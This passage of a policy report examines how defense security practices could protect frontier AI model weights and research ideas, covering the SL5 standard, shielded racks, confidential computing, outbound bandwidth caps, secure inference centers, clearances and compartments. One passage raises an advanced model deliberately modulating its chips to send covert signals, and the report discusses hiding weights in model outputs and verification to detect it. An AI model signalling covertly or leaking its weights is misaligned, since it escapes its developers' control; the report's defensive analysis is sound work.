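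DoD was slow to build on its own success. The leaders of HACMS hoped military contracts would start to require proofs of correctness. Fisher notes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving trucks, and that Congress directed DoD to study them. But HACMS ran during roughly the same years as the weapon tests in GAO's 2018 audit, so one part of DoD was proving its code correct while others were shipping weapons with default passwords.

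### Networks that held against red teams

Working military networks have had more modest successes. DOT&E's red teams had more trouble getting into networks and staying there during fiscal 2018, which DOT&E attributed both to better defenses and to the teams having too little time to prepare their attacks. The Army's red team alone took part in more than 200 events that year. A separate review of exercises from fiscal 2014 to 2017 found that defenders were getting better at noticing intruders, which makes it more likely that at least some of the improvement was real.

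After a bad assessment, one command reported itself to senior DoD leaders and made the repairs a top priority. Within 60 days it fixed every weakness the assessors had found, and the assessors checked the fixes. Few of the programs in GAO's audits fixed their weaknesses that quickly.

DOT&E reported that by fiscal 2022 at least two commands had protected their headquarters networks so well that red teams could not break in, or could not move around when given initial access. Zero Trust designs are meant to confine intruders in this way. They constantly check users and devices, split the network into small segments, encrypt the data and give each user only the access their work requires.

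DOT&E saw good results from partial versions of Zero Trust, but many organizations had trouble limiting users to the data they needed. It did not attribute the two commands' success to Zero Trust, so the evidence for the design is suggestive at best. It repeatedly credited trained defenders, whom it called the most critical factor in surviving an attack. An AI company that bought the technology without hiring people to monitor it would probably benefit much less.

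The same assessments found that, in layered defenses, lower-level units relied completely on protections run by a higher headquarters and did not know when those protections failed. If all eight layers of RAND's SL5 depend on one login system or one monitoring team, an attacker may have to defeat only that system or team.

### Conditions behind the successes

Size and stability probably matter most. A small team can examine every line of seL4, and the full description of AES fits in a short document. Both can stay the same for years while people attack them. Fisher and colleagues recommend proving correct only the few parts of a system that can contain failures in the rest. An AI company's software changes daily and is far too large to examine line by line, but the code that controls access to the weights could be small and change rarely.

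The successful systems also needed few people to hold the secret. Only a small number of officers can take part in launching a missile. Encryption fits this pattern despite its billions of users, because everyone may know how AES works and only the key has to stay secret. Access to an AI model's weights could also be limited to a few people, even if millions of customers use the model. Research ideas fit the pattern much less well, as the Fuchs case suggests.

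In each case where defense security worked, someone put security ahead of convenience. At the end of Phase 1, the HACMS quadcopter could fly safely but had only about 80 percent of its route-following ability, and the researchers accepted that. The CIA put convenience ahead of security on the network that held its hacking tools. AI companies compete on speed and features, so they would find it hard to accept a similarly unfinished product.

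The extra officers and the years of writing proofs took money, but budgets don't explain which systems succeeded. The weapon programs that failed their cyber tests also had large budgets, as did the NSA when it left its security fixes unfinished after the Snowden leaks.

Attack testing by outsiders is a better guide. Cryptographers with no stake in AES tried to break it, and the HACMS red team did not build the vehicles it attacked. There is much less public evidence of this kind for nuclear weapons. These are only a few cases, though, and looking only at what successes share can make a coincidence look like a cause.

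### How much can outsiders check?

The most convincing successes are also the least secret. Anyone can download the code of the HACMS quadcopter or study AES and look for a flaw. Many capable people have a reason to try, because finding one would establish their careers and they risk only their time.

Most of the nuclear record is not public. DOT&E took part in assessments of nuclear command and control in fiscal 2018, but the results are classified. Four years later it met with 20 organizations involved in that system and reported "many important improvements" without describing them. It also said that the system lacked the spare capacity to be tested while operating. There are good reasons to hide the weaknesses of nuclear command networks, but outsiders then have to trust the people who run them. The public learned about Minot because someone told a newspaper, and about Y-12 because the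 intruders wanted publicity.

Secrecy has now spread to civilian encryption. According to Soghoian, NIST's December 3 statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the unpublished discoveries. Experts who have seen the findings have reportedly agreed not to discuss them. A short delay makes sense, since publishing an attack before people can protect themselves would help criminals. But system owners have to decide what to replace first, and for now they are relying on rumors and hints in the NSA's guidance.

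Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. It may have known and left civilian systems exposed, perhaps because it was using the flaws itself. Or two companies may have found something that the agency's large staff of mathematicians had missed. Only people with access to classified information know which is true.

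## Which physical and technical controls would protect AI model weights?

Defense methods suit model weights better than most of an AI company's other assets, mainly because weights are so large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls them "uniquely defensible" for this reason. The report, which drew on 21 security experts, also warns that the AI data centers now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

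Some defense controls would work for an AI company almost unchanged. Others would need new engineering, and a few would stop the company from selling its best model to the public.

### The SL5 Standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart and colleagues released as version 0.1 in March 2026, is the most explicit attempt to apply classified practice to AI. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5, the level meant to stop top-priority state operations, by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

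Few of the standard's controls are new. It takes 43 from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls, and adds instructions for AI. Its building requirements come from the intelligence agencies' construction rules for SCIFs. A company that followed only this draft would fall short of SL5, because the complete version will build on DoD's rules for cloud systems that hold Secret information. The government's own work on the subject is at an earlier stage. NIST published a first draft of guidance on AI data center security in July 2026.

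The design has two nested networks. The outer one, the SL5 Network, is for research and for the company's own use of its models. It has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. Encrypted links can extend it across several buildings, including offices in another city. Inside it are "weight enclaves," smaller isolated networks for the machines that load the weights. An engineer on the outer network can send a question to a model in an enclave and get an answer, but can't open the weights or run unapproved code next to them.

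This air gap is more like SIPRNet and JWICS, the classified networks that Manning and Teixeira used, than a single computer in a locked room. Thousands of people could work on the outer network, and some will make mistakes or turn out to be spies. The enclaves are the more valuable part of the design because logging in to the outer network does not give access to the weights.

### Controls that transfer with little change

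Any room where someone can access the SL5 Network must follow SCIF rules. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows, and nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, which keeps a second person from slipping in behind the first. Two authorized people must be present at all times. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is outside a safe.

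Builders and guards already know how to secure a SCIF, and little of that work depends on what the computers inside are calculating. The main difficulty is size. A SCIF is often a suite of offices, while an AI data center needs large openings for power and cooling, none of which can weaken the security barrier. Some SCIF rules also matter less for AI. Soundproofing protects conversations about research, but it isn't needed to protect weights, because 2 trillion numbers are too many to leak through speech. Thiergart and colleagues therefore let a company apply a subset of the rules, depending on whether it wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the theft of research.

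AI companies can also adopt the two-person rule used for nuclear weapons, and they can enforce it with cryptography as well as guards. A company can split a decryption key between two employees so that neither can unlock the weights alone. The standard requires one of the two to come from the highest of its five staff-vetting tiers.

Where the network links two buildings, all traffic passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers. If one device has a bug or a back door, the other still protects the data. The NSA applies the same "Rule of Two" when it lets agencies protect classified data with commercial products. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the protected area must also run through hardened, alarmed conduit, which ordinary SCIF rules require only for unencrypted traffic.

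Using two suppliers doesn't protect against a mathematical flaw that both devices share. If both use the same public-key method to agree on their keys, anyone who breaks that method can defeat both, and the discoveries announced in December 2026 make this a practical concern. A company could choose devices that use different methods, or have trusted staff load the keys by hand. It normally can't buy the devices that the NSA certifies for classified traffic, which are reserved for the government and its contractors. The standard accepts a lower federal certification and leaves open whether that is enough against the attackers it is meant to stop.

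The building rules transfer more easily than the inspections. A defense contractor needs a government agency to approve its SCIF, but under the standard an AI company's own chief security officer or site manager approves the building. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance at all. The defense contractor MORSECORP set a discouraging precedent when it overstated its own security score. Even an honest security chief may feel pressure to open a data center on time.

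### Controls that need new engineering

**Shielded racks.** The racks that run protected models go inside metal enclosures, and the building itself is also shielded. The NSA specification behind this rule requires the metal to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power, across frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Defense engineers have built such enclosures for decades, but a rack of AI chips gives off far more heat than an office computer, so large cooling pipes and power lines have to enter the enclosure without letting signals out.

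AI also adds a threat that the original rules were not written to address. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced model could deliberately vary the electrical activity of its chips to send messages through the air. They have not settled whether the racks need the full NSA specification. IAPS reports that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against eavesdropping on its emissions. It also reports that secret chip designs make the hardware hard for independent researchers to study, so evidence to settle the question may be slow to arrive.

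**Signed code.** In an enclave, software may run only if the company has tested and cryptographically signed it. High-security systems have long used lists of approved programs, and such a list would probably have stopped the agent.btz worm from running on DoD's classified computers.

Such lists work best when software rarely changes, but AI researchers change theirs constantly. The standard forbids them from typing and running code interactively inside an enclave, so the code for every experiment that uses the weights must first be tested and signed. This would most affect researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they can't do their work without the weights. Experiments that don't need the weights, including those written by AI models, can run in confined machines on the outer network without full human review.

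A signature also covers only one program at a time. An attacker who controlled the surrounding computer might get data out by combining several approved operations, even if each is harmless alone. The standard suggests using chips that accept operations only in an approved order, or larger combined programs checked for leaks as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether either approach is practical for training and research.

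Confidential computing protects weights while a chip is using them by keeping the readable copy inside the chip's protected area. According to Irregular, RAND's 2024 study recommended it for SL4 and SL5.

In outline, the manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip. When the chip starts, it measures the software it has loaded and signs a report, a step called attestation. A separate system checks the report and sends the chip the decryption key for the weights only if the chip is genuine and runs approved software. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them in memory that the host server cannot read. Data traveling between chips must also be encrypted.

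An administrator with full control of the host would then see only scrambled data. This would largely separate the ability to maintain a system from the ability to read its contents, a separation the NSA and Teixeira's unit failed to make.

Confidential computing for model weights is already partly on the market. NVIDIA has published a design in which an AI company delivers encrypted weights to a customer's own data center, where the machines must pass attestation. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that a thief would have to break the same protections that keep customers' questions private. Businesses therefore have a commercial reason to pay for confidential computing, but not for shielded racks.

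Existing chips still fall short of the standard. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area of the server's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights. The standard calls for the AI chip to enforce these protections itself, and Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, suggests this is possible. Commercial chip makers also don't promise to resist physical attacks, which a state could carry out by planting a technician in a data center.

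Chip makers need years to add such features and must add them before they finalize a design. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether suitable chips will exist in time. AI companies also buy chips from several makers. OpenAI announced deals with Broadcom and AMD in October 2025 to supplement its NVIDIA chips, and each design has its own security architecture. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* by elsiejang1 concludes that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip that runs them.

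A common set of rules for releasing weights to approved chips would help. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company OPAQUE published one, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026, but that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

All of these controls also assume that nobody has tampered with the chip. Someone who alters a chip at the factory can bypass all of its protections, so the standard calls for X-rays, electrical tests and checks on a sample of each delivery. The public can learn little from DoD's practical experience in this area, since none of the weapon tests in GAO's 2018 audit covered counterfeit parts. Private companies can use DoD's Trusted Foundry program, which vets chip manufacturers, only if they are working for the government.

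### Limiting how fast data can leave

The standard's most original control is a hardware device on the enclave's boundary that caps the rate at which data can leave. It is designed to work even if the other controls have failed, whatever the computers inside are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits the idea to a 2024 proposal by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The cap does not slow the delivery of training material into the enclave.

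A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending the whole file out at 10 gigabits a second, a normal speed for a data center link, takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

The same cap limits the model's answers. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token takes about four bytes.

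| Outbound limit | Tokens it can carry per second | Time for 2 terabytes to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | About 310 million | 27 minutes |
| 32 megabits a second | 1 million | Under 6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | About 31,000 | 185 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | About 3,100 | 5 years |

These times are upper bounds because a thief can compress the weights to well below one byte per parameter, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) showed in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

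Even 185 days may be too short to detect a theft. Of the six defense losses whose timing is public, only Manning's was discovered within that time. An AI company would need to notice intruders much faster than these organizations did, or set a much lower cap. Thiergart and colleagues have not chosen a number for the cap, which they say depends on the attacker and the model's size. A slow theft is less useful, though, if the model is out of date by the time the copy is complete.

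The bandwidth cap protects only large files. A small model of 20 gigabytes would get through a 1-megabit-per-second link in under two days, and 10 megabytes of training code would take 80 seconds. The cap also has to cover every cable, because IAPS notes that thieves can use both the main network and the separate networks through which technicians manage the machines.

It also does not stop someone from walking out with a drive, as Snowden and Williams did. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The company depends on the two-person rule, searches at the door, and chips that never output a readable copy of the weights to prevent that kind of theft.

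The cap is tolerable for a company's own staff, since at 1 megabit a second the enclave could send out enough text for more than 5,000 people to read continuously. AI agents are harder to accommodate because they write far more than people read. The standard suggests keeping a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only results. It also suggests having the strongest model send out a short plan for an experiment, which weaker models on the outer network could carry out.

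### Selling access to the public

A large public service could not operate under a cap this low. If it sends out a million tokens a second, it needs 32 megabits a second, and at that rate an attacker could copy out the 2-terabyte file in under six days. That figure assumes the attacker replaces every answer with pieces of the weights, which customers would notice at once. Hiding the data in normal-looking answers would take longer, but perhaps not long enough to prevent the theft.

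Spreading the service over 50 data centers would cut the traffic at each to 0.64 megabits a second and raise the time needed to steal the weights from any one of them to about 290 days. But the company would then have to guard 50 copies of the weights, one in each data center, and an attacker who got into all of them could take a different piece from each and still finish in six days.

The standard avoids the problem by banning publicly accessible components from the SL5 Network. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, and they expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. They may be right, but until AI reaches that point, AI companies need customers to help pay for their data centers.

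One way researchers have proposed to ease the conflict is to compress the answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to compress chatbot text to less than 2 bits per token without losing a word. At that rate, a link of about 1.7 megabits a second could carry a million tokens a second, and copying the weights out through it would take more than three months. A computer outside the enclave would restore the text before sending it to the customer. It would have to run the same small model with identical results, because tiny numerical differences between machines can make decoding fail.

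The same researchers tried a more extreme method in which the strong model sends no text. A weak model drafts an answer, asks the strong model ten yes-or-no questions about it and revises the draft, so only ten bits leave the enclave. On math, science and coding tests, the weak model corrected its answers to between 7 and 72 percent of the problems that it had failed and the strong model had solved.

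Much of that gain had little to do with the strong model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the weak model fixed 7.9 percent of such failures with the strong model's help and 6.5 percent when it answered its own questions. The strong model was also given the correct solutions, which would not be available for a customer's question. People who pay for the best model are unlikely to accept this as a substitute.

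Checking the model's answers for hidden data looks more promising. An AI model picks each word partly at random, but a computer that knows the random numbers can repeat the process and check whether it gets nearly the same text. Hidden data would make the text differ. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models of up to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, the method cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5 percent. The paper estimates that this would increase the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days.

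If the method worked as well on the 2-terabyte model, stealing the weights would take more than three years instead of six days. However, leading models are far larger than those tested, and the computers that do the checking need their own copy of the weights and very strong protection. The method also covers only data hidden in answers, so the company would still have to block other ways of stealing the weights.

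A simpler compromise is to keep the strongest model in an enclave and sell a weaker one from an ordinary data center. The standard permits this because it applies only to models the company itself designates as needing SL5. The company would lose sales whenever a rival offered its best model to everyone.

### Training at several sites

The standard also restricts how companies train their models. Each enclave must fit in one facility and may not have a direct network connection to another enclave. Companies sometimes want to train one model at several sites, perhaps because no single site has enough electricity. The sites usually do this by repeatedly exchanging corrections to the weights, and a full set is about as large as the model. If a link were slow enough that a thief needed 185 days to copy the weights, one uncompressed exchange would also take about 185 days.

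Thiergart and colleagues suggest that couriers could carry the corrections between sites once a day on encrypted drives, but they call the idea speculative. It would also bring back the regular use of portable drives, which is how agent.btz crossed DoD's air gap. Encryption would protect the contents of a lost drive, but an infected machine could still write malicious files to the drive before encrypting it. The alternative is to rely on a fast link protected by several encryption devices in series. Whether such a link can withstand the best state attackers is another open question in the standard, and the answer could determine whether training at several sites is compatible with SL5.

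### RAND's secure inference data centers

In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a narrower solution, in which secure facilities would only run finished models, a task called inference, and leave training and experiments to other sites. Designers would include only the few functions that inference needs, instead of adding controls to an ordinary data center.

RAND's design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a sensor at the other, so nothing can travel backward even if an attacker controls the software at both ends. Militaries have long used diodes to bring data into classified networks without letting any out. But an AI service has to return answers, and a one-way link that carries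 answers out could carry weights out too. Diodes make the paths easier to control, but operators still have to limit or check what leaves.

RAND also wants formal methods, the mathematical proofs used to secure DARPA's helicopter, for the most critical components and for the rules by which the separate parts communicate. These are small enough for this to be realistic. In Galois' *HighVoltage*, a project that RAND funds, engineers will use AI to try to verify about 1,200 lines of code that set up encrypted connections in the Linux operating system. A complete AI service contains far more code, so RAND's designers have to cut features before they can prove much.

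In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Steve Comer of RAND and William Young, a security consultant, worked through the design of an AI data center that could resist a state attacker. They chose fixed software, no networking, tight limits on what people may bring in, and as few staff on site as possible. The service would run intermittently, and users would have to accept delays. They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside."

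RAND recommends the facilities it designed for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use, because they have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software gives attackers fewer chances to insert malicious code, but as with DoD's weapons, flaws found after the facility opens are hard to repair. A facility that is hard to update could also soon be running an old model.

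RAND says companies could build these facilities today with proven technologies. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve, but that study covered AI companies as they normally operate, with researchers, customers and frequent updates. RAND did not base its new claim on red-team attacks against a finished building, and it recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step. The prototypes will need hostile testing, because engineers can be wrongly confident in a design, as Boeing's were in their original helicopter.

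## Would clearances and compartments keep AI research secret?

An AI company can restrict access to its model weights and slow attempts to copy them, but a valuable research idea may fit into a few sentences of conversation. Defense agencies protect this kind of knowledge mainly with clearances and compartments. Compartments would reduce what a single spy could take from an AI company, but would also hamper its research. The evidence that clearance vetting can identify future spies is weak.

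### Why ideas leak more easily than weights

RAND's July 2026 study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers new model designs, better ways of selecting training data, and techniques for running a finished model cheaply. One training recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and in its developers' memories, and a thief needs only one of these.

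Some ideas are hard to steal because of their size, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. But the researchers saw no strong link between an idea's value and how hard it is to steal. Experts told them that something as important as the attention mechanism, the core of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

A stolen idea can improve every model the thief trains afterward, but only if the thief also has chips, data and good engineers. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a year's worth of stolen ideas could cut the thief's computing needs by nearly two-thirds.

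### What RAND's experts recommended

The RAND team consulted 20 experts, half at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half remotely, and held eight longer interviews. The experts rated which attacks each of RAND's five classes of attacker could carry out and how well different defenses would work. The team compared the two sets of ratings to find security levels that were too weak or too strict.

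The final list has 44 methods of attack in nine categories, 38 of them from RAND's earlier study of weights. The six new ones are watching or listening to an office from outside, bugging it from inside, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, getting them from former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks information. The experts worried most about human sources, including researchers who say too much at a conference without realizing it.

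The study's five insight security levels (ISLs) address the same attackers as SL1 to SL5. Each builds on the protections for weights and on the levels below it.

| Level | Compartments | Some of the demands on staff and offices |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | None | Software that detects intruders on important devices |
| ISL2 | Informal: teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
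| ISL3 | Formal: code words, lists of authorized people, access limits that software enforces | Screening of new hires, monitoring for unusual behavior, no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Approval for foreign travel, disclosure of risky relationships, review of publications, searches on leaving |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments | Government clearances or an equivalent, no remote work, possibly living on site |

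The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and the need for compartments, but they disagreed about the top. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most people with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against states. Few disputed that the strictest measures would be costly.

Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research, while three specialized in human espionage, so the study is better evidence about how ideas leak than about how much the defenses would slow researchers. RAND also takes no position on which ideas deserve protection.

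### What a clearance investigation can find

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes how the US government decides who gets a security clearance. An agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor each applicant. The applicant fills out a long questionnaire, and the agency checks credit, citizenship and law-enforcement records. It may then grant an interim clearance. An investigator verifies the answers and, for more sensitive jobs, interviews the applicant and people who know them. Finally, an official called an adjudicator weighs the file against government-wide guidelines.

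Those who pass enter continuous vetting, an automated system that keeps checking records on terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit and other matters. It is replacing the practice of reinvestigating people every five to ten years. It covers more than 3.8 million people, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's personnel vetting, clearance process still plagued by problems*.

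This system can detect an arrest, a sudden debt or an undeclared trip much sooner than the old one could, but it can't detect anything that leaves no record. It doesn't flag a researcher who explains a training method to a friend over dinner, or an employee who quietly comes to believe that the company's work should be public.

### How well vetting predicts betrayal

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses since 1947. At least 138, about two-thirds, held a clearance when they began, so investigators repeatedly approved people who later committed these offenses. The figure doesn't measure how often vetting fails, because people with clearances are the ones with secrets to give away, and nobody knows how many rejected applicants would have become spies.

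Most of these people probably had no such plan when they applied. An earlier report in the same series, quoted by History News Network, found that very few people seek access to secrets intending to spy, and recommended putting more effort into reassessing experienced staff than into checking newcomers. Of 11 recent spies described by The Washington Times (2008), nine had clearances. Better entry checks might still have stopped three of those nine, who had hidden part of their past or used false identities or documents to get their clearances.

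Spies usually get caught in other ways. *Be Aware*, a guide for clearance holders, lists informants inside foreign intelligence services, routine counterintelligence work, tips from friends or spouses, and the spies' own mistakes. An AI company has no informants in foreign intelligence services, so it would depend on the government for that source.

The methods of investigation also have little research behind them. MITRE's *Screening & Vetting* concludes that they grew out of good ideas and anecdotes rather than studies of behavior. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, then spent 2022 to 2025 studying which facts in a file matter most to adjudicators' decisions. This research can make the decisions more consistent, but the facts that lead adjudicators to refuse a clearance may not predict betrayal.

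Screening for rare offenders tends to flag far more innocent people than guilty ones, as the polygraph, which some agencies use, shows. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) advised the government not to rely on it for screening employees. In an example from the same study, reported in The Vindicator's *Are Polygraphs Lying?*, 10 spies work among 10,000 employees. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also fail about 1,600 loyal people. At the same error rates, an AI company with 1,000 employees and one spy would have to investigate about 160 innocent people and would still have a one in five chance of missing the spy. Private employers generally may not use polygraphs, but a computer system that flags unusual behavior has the same problem.

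Official reviews have covered the speed of vetting more than its results. GAO put the clearance process on its list of high-risk programs in 2018, partly because the government had no measures of the quality of its investigations. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics from seven agencies and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. Most agencies in a separate GAO survey said that continuous vetting had reduced risk, saved money or helped in some other way, but their opinions don't show how many spies it caught.

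Clearances also can't erase what people remember after they leave. Ten of the offenders in Herbig's study had lost their access and relied on memory, including Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee who received a life sentence. AI researchers change jobs often, and many go to competitors. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign government, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that an engineer had passed on a remembered idea.

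### A private version of the clearance

The SL5 task force proposes that AI companies vet their own employees (Thiergart et al.). Companies would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the people who look after the model weights. Everyone would complete a "Private SF-86," modeled on the government's questionnaire, and the company would check the answers against sources it can lawfully use. The top two levels would add interviews with the employee and with references. The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

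Employees' obligations also increase with the level. At SenL-3, they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, they must also give notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after they leave the job.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is "inherently limited." A company can buy credit reports and court records, but it cannot search intelligence files or banks' confidential reports of suspicious payments. The SL5 Task Force's later *Personnel Screening* lets companies choose between these levels of private vetting and a partnership with the government, and describes the partnership as the stronger option.

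The levels are also better suited to protecting weights than ideas, because the draft assigns them by access to protected models and critical infrastructure. A researcher who knows the company's best methods but has no access to the weights could get too little vetting.

### Privacy law and foreign researchers

Most leading AI companies are based in California, where the law limits secret background checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character must describe the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, testified that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. A candidate working for a foreign service could learn from the report what investigators suspect, though the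 same rules let an innocent candidate correct a mistake.

Monitoring after hiring raises similar problems. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* leaves open whether the monitoring it calls for is feasible under California and Illinois privacy laws. It also offers no agreed way to screen foreign citizens, or staff in foreign offices, to an equivalent standard.

RAND's ISL5 includes a citizens-only rule as an example of how to protect the most sensitive ideas. Such a rule would exclude many valuable researchers, some of whom would take their skills to rival countries. As of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States had been born or educated abroad, according to an estimate cited by Just Security. Many of them are now US citizens, so the rule would exclude a smaller share.

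The government can also impose nationality rules without warning. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it cut off access for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

Just Security recommends judging people by their conduct and contacts instead, as US arms-export rules already allow in some cases. Most employees would need only basic checks, while those who could move weights or disable safeguards would face close scrutiny. Some exclusions would remain because the government's policy is to deny Chinese nationals licenses for military technical data. A company might therefore have to keep them out of tests that try to get weapons information from a model.

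### What compartments cost researchers

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, remains the best-known test of compartments in research. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. In his memoir he argued that this improved efficiency as well as security, because it kept people focused on their work. The physicist Leo Szilard disagreed and blamed compartments for serious delays.

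Richard Feynman, who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, described two problems caused by secrecy in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge were storing material in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because nobody had told them what made it dangerous. At Los Alamos, a team of young technicians completed three sets of calculations in nine months without knowing their purpose. After Feynman got permission to explain the purpose, the team completed nine in three months, partly because they invented better methods. These are one man's recollections, but they show how people who don't understand their work can miss dangers and improvements.

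Compartments did not keep out Soviet spies. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both worked at Los Alamos, where the director, Robert Oppenheimer, had persuaded Groves to let scientists discuss their work across divisions. Stricter rules might have limited what the two men learned, but they might also have slowed work on the laboratory's hardest problems. George Koval spied at Oak Ridge and another site, where the rules were tighter. His job checking radiation safety took him into many buildings. Like the system administrators in later cases, he needed broad access to do ordinary work.

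AI research would suffer in similar ways. A new training method may work only with a certain model design or mix of data, so someone has to understand all three. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that ISL5's ban on working in two top compartments would be especially hard on AI researchers for this reason.

An AI assistant that can search a company's whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets in a suggestion to another team, a problem Groves never faced. RAND's ISL4 bans assistants that send code to outside suppliers, but an internal assistant with too much access could breach compartments just as easily.

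### The case for cheap secrecy

Supporters of secrecy can reply that a company doesn't need to keep an idea secret forever. If methods improve threefold a year, a rival who is six months behind needs about 1.7 times as much computing power to get the same result. Limiting who knows about an idea can therefore give a company a large advantage, and RAND judges that its two lowest levels impose little burden. Imperfect secrecy can also be useful. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union only a year or two on its first bomb, since it still had to find uranium and build the factories.

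The argument gets weaker as the measures get stricter. If compartments delayed rivals by six months but slowed the company's own research by a fifth, the company would lose about two and a half months of progress every year, cancelling its gain after about two and a half years. With a smaller slowdown, or a longer delay for rivals, the gain would last longer. Nobody has published good measurements of either effect.

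A product can also reveal some of the ideas behind it. Once a company sells a model that visibly reasons through a problem before answering, competitors know that the approach works and can try to reproduce it. RAND notes that some advantages last only weeks. Strict secrecy makes the most sense for a method that competitors can't infer from the product and are unlikely to discover soon on their own.

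### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Secret research is also harder for outsiders to check. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. RAND cites it as an idea that, if stolen before publication, would have given the thief a lasting advantage. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, which let outsiders study its weaknesses, such as a tendency to produce models that flatter their users. If one company had kept the method secret, its rivals would have built worse chatbots for a while, and independent safety researchers would have known less about the flaws in every company's chatbots.

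At ISL4, the company reviews employees' papers and social media posts that might touch on sensitive work. Reviewers could also hold back embarrassing safety results, and outsiders would rarely know. Compartments can hide problems from people inside the company too, as secrecy did among DoD's weapon programs.

A company can reduce this harm by keeping its training methods secret while still publishing its test results, its safety incidents and the way it measures dangerous abilities. A few independent researchers could examine the secret work on site, with a contractual right to publish their conclusions. The public would still have to trust those researchers, but that is better than trusting only the company.

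### Measures that need no clearance system

Most of ISL2 and much of ISL3 look worth adopting now. A company can identify its few most valuable methods, share them only with the teams that use them, and leave other research open. It can keep that work off personal devices and give each AI assistant no more access than the person using it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI companies could start on the three lowest levels today, although ISL3 would noticeably restrict how people work.

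Training should cover friendly strangers at conferences who ask good technical questions, because many researchers would not recognize this as spying. Exit interviews can remind departing employees which ideas they may not take to a new job. Both are cheap and address the leaks through people that most worried RAND's experts.

Regular attention to current staff is probably a better use of vetting effort than a very elaborate check at hiring. Teixeira's colleagues noticed his behavior but did not fully report it. Employees are more likely to report a concern if the first response is a conversation rather than a dismissal. They also need a protected way to report safety problems, and any secrecy agreement should state that it does not stop them from going to a regulator.

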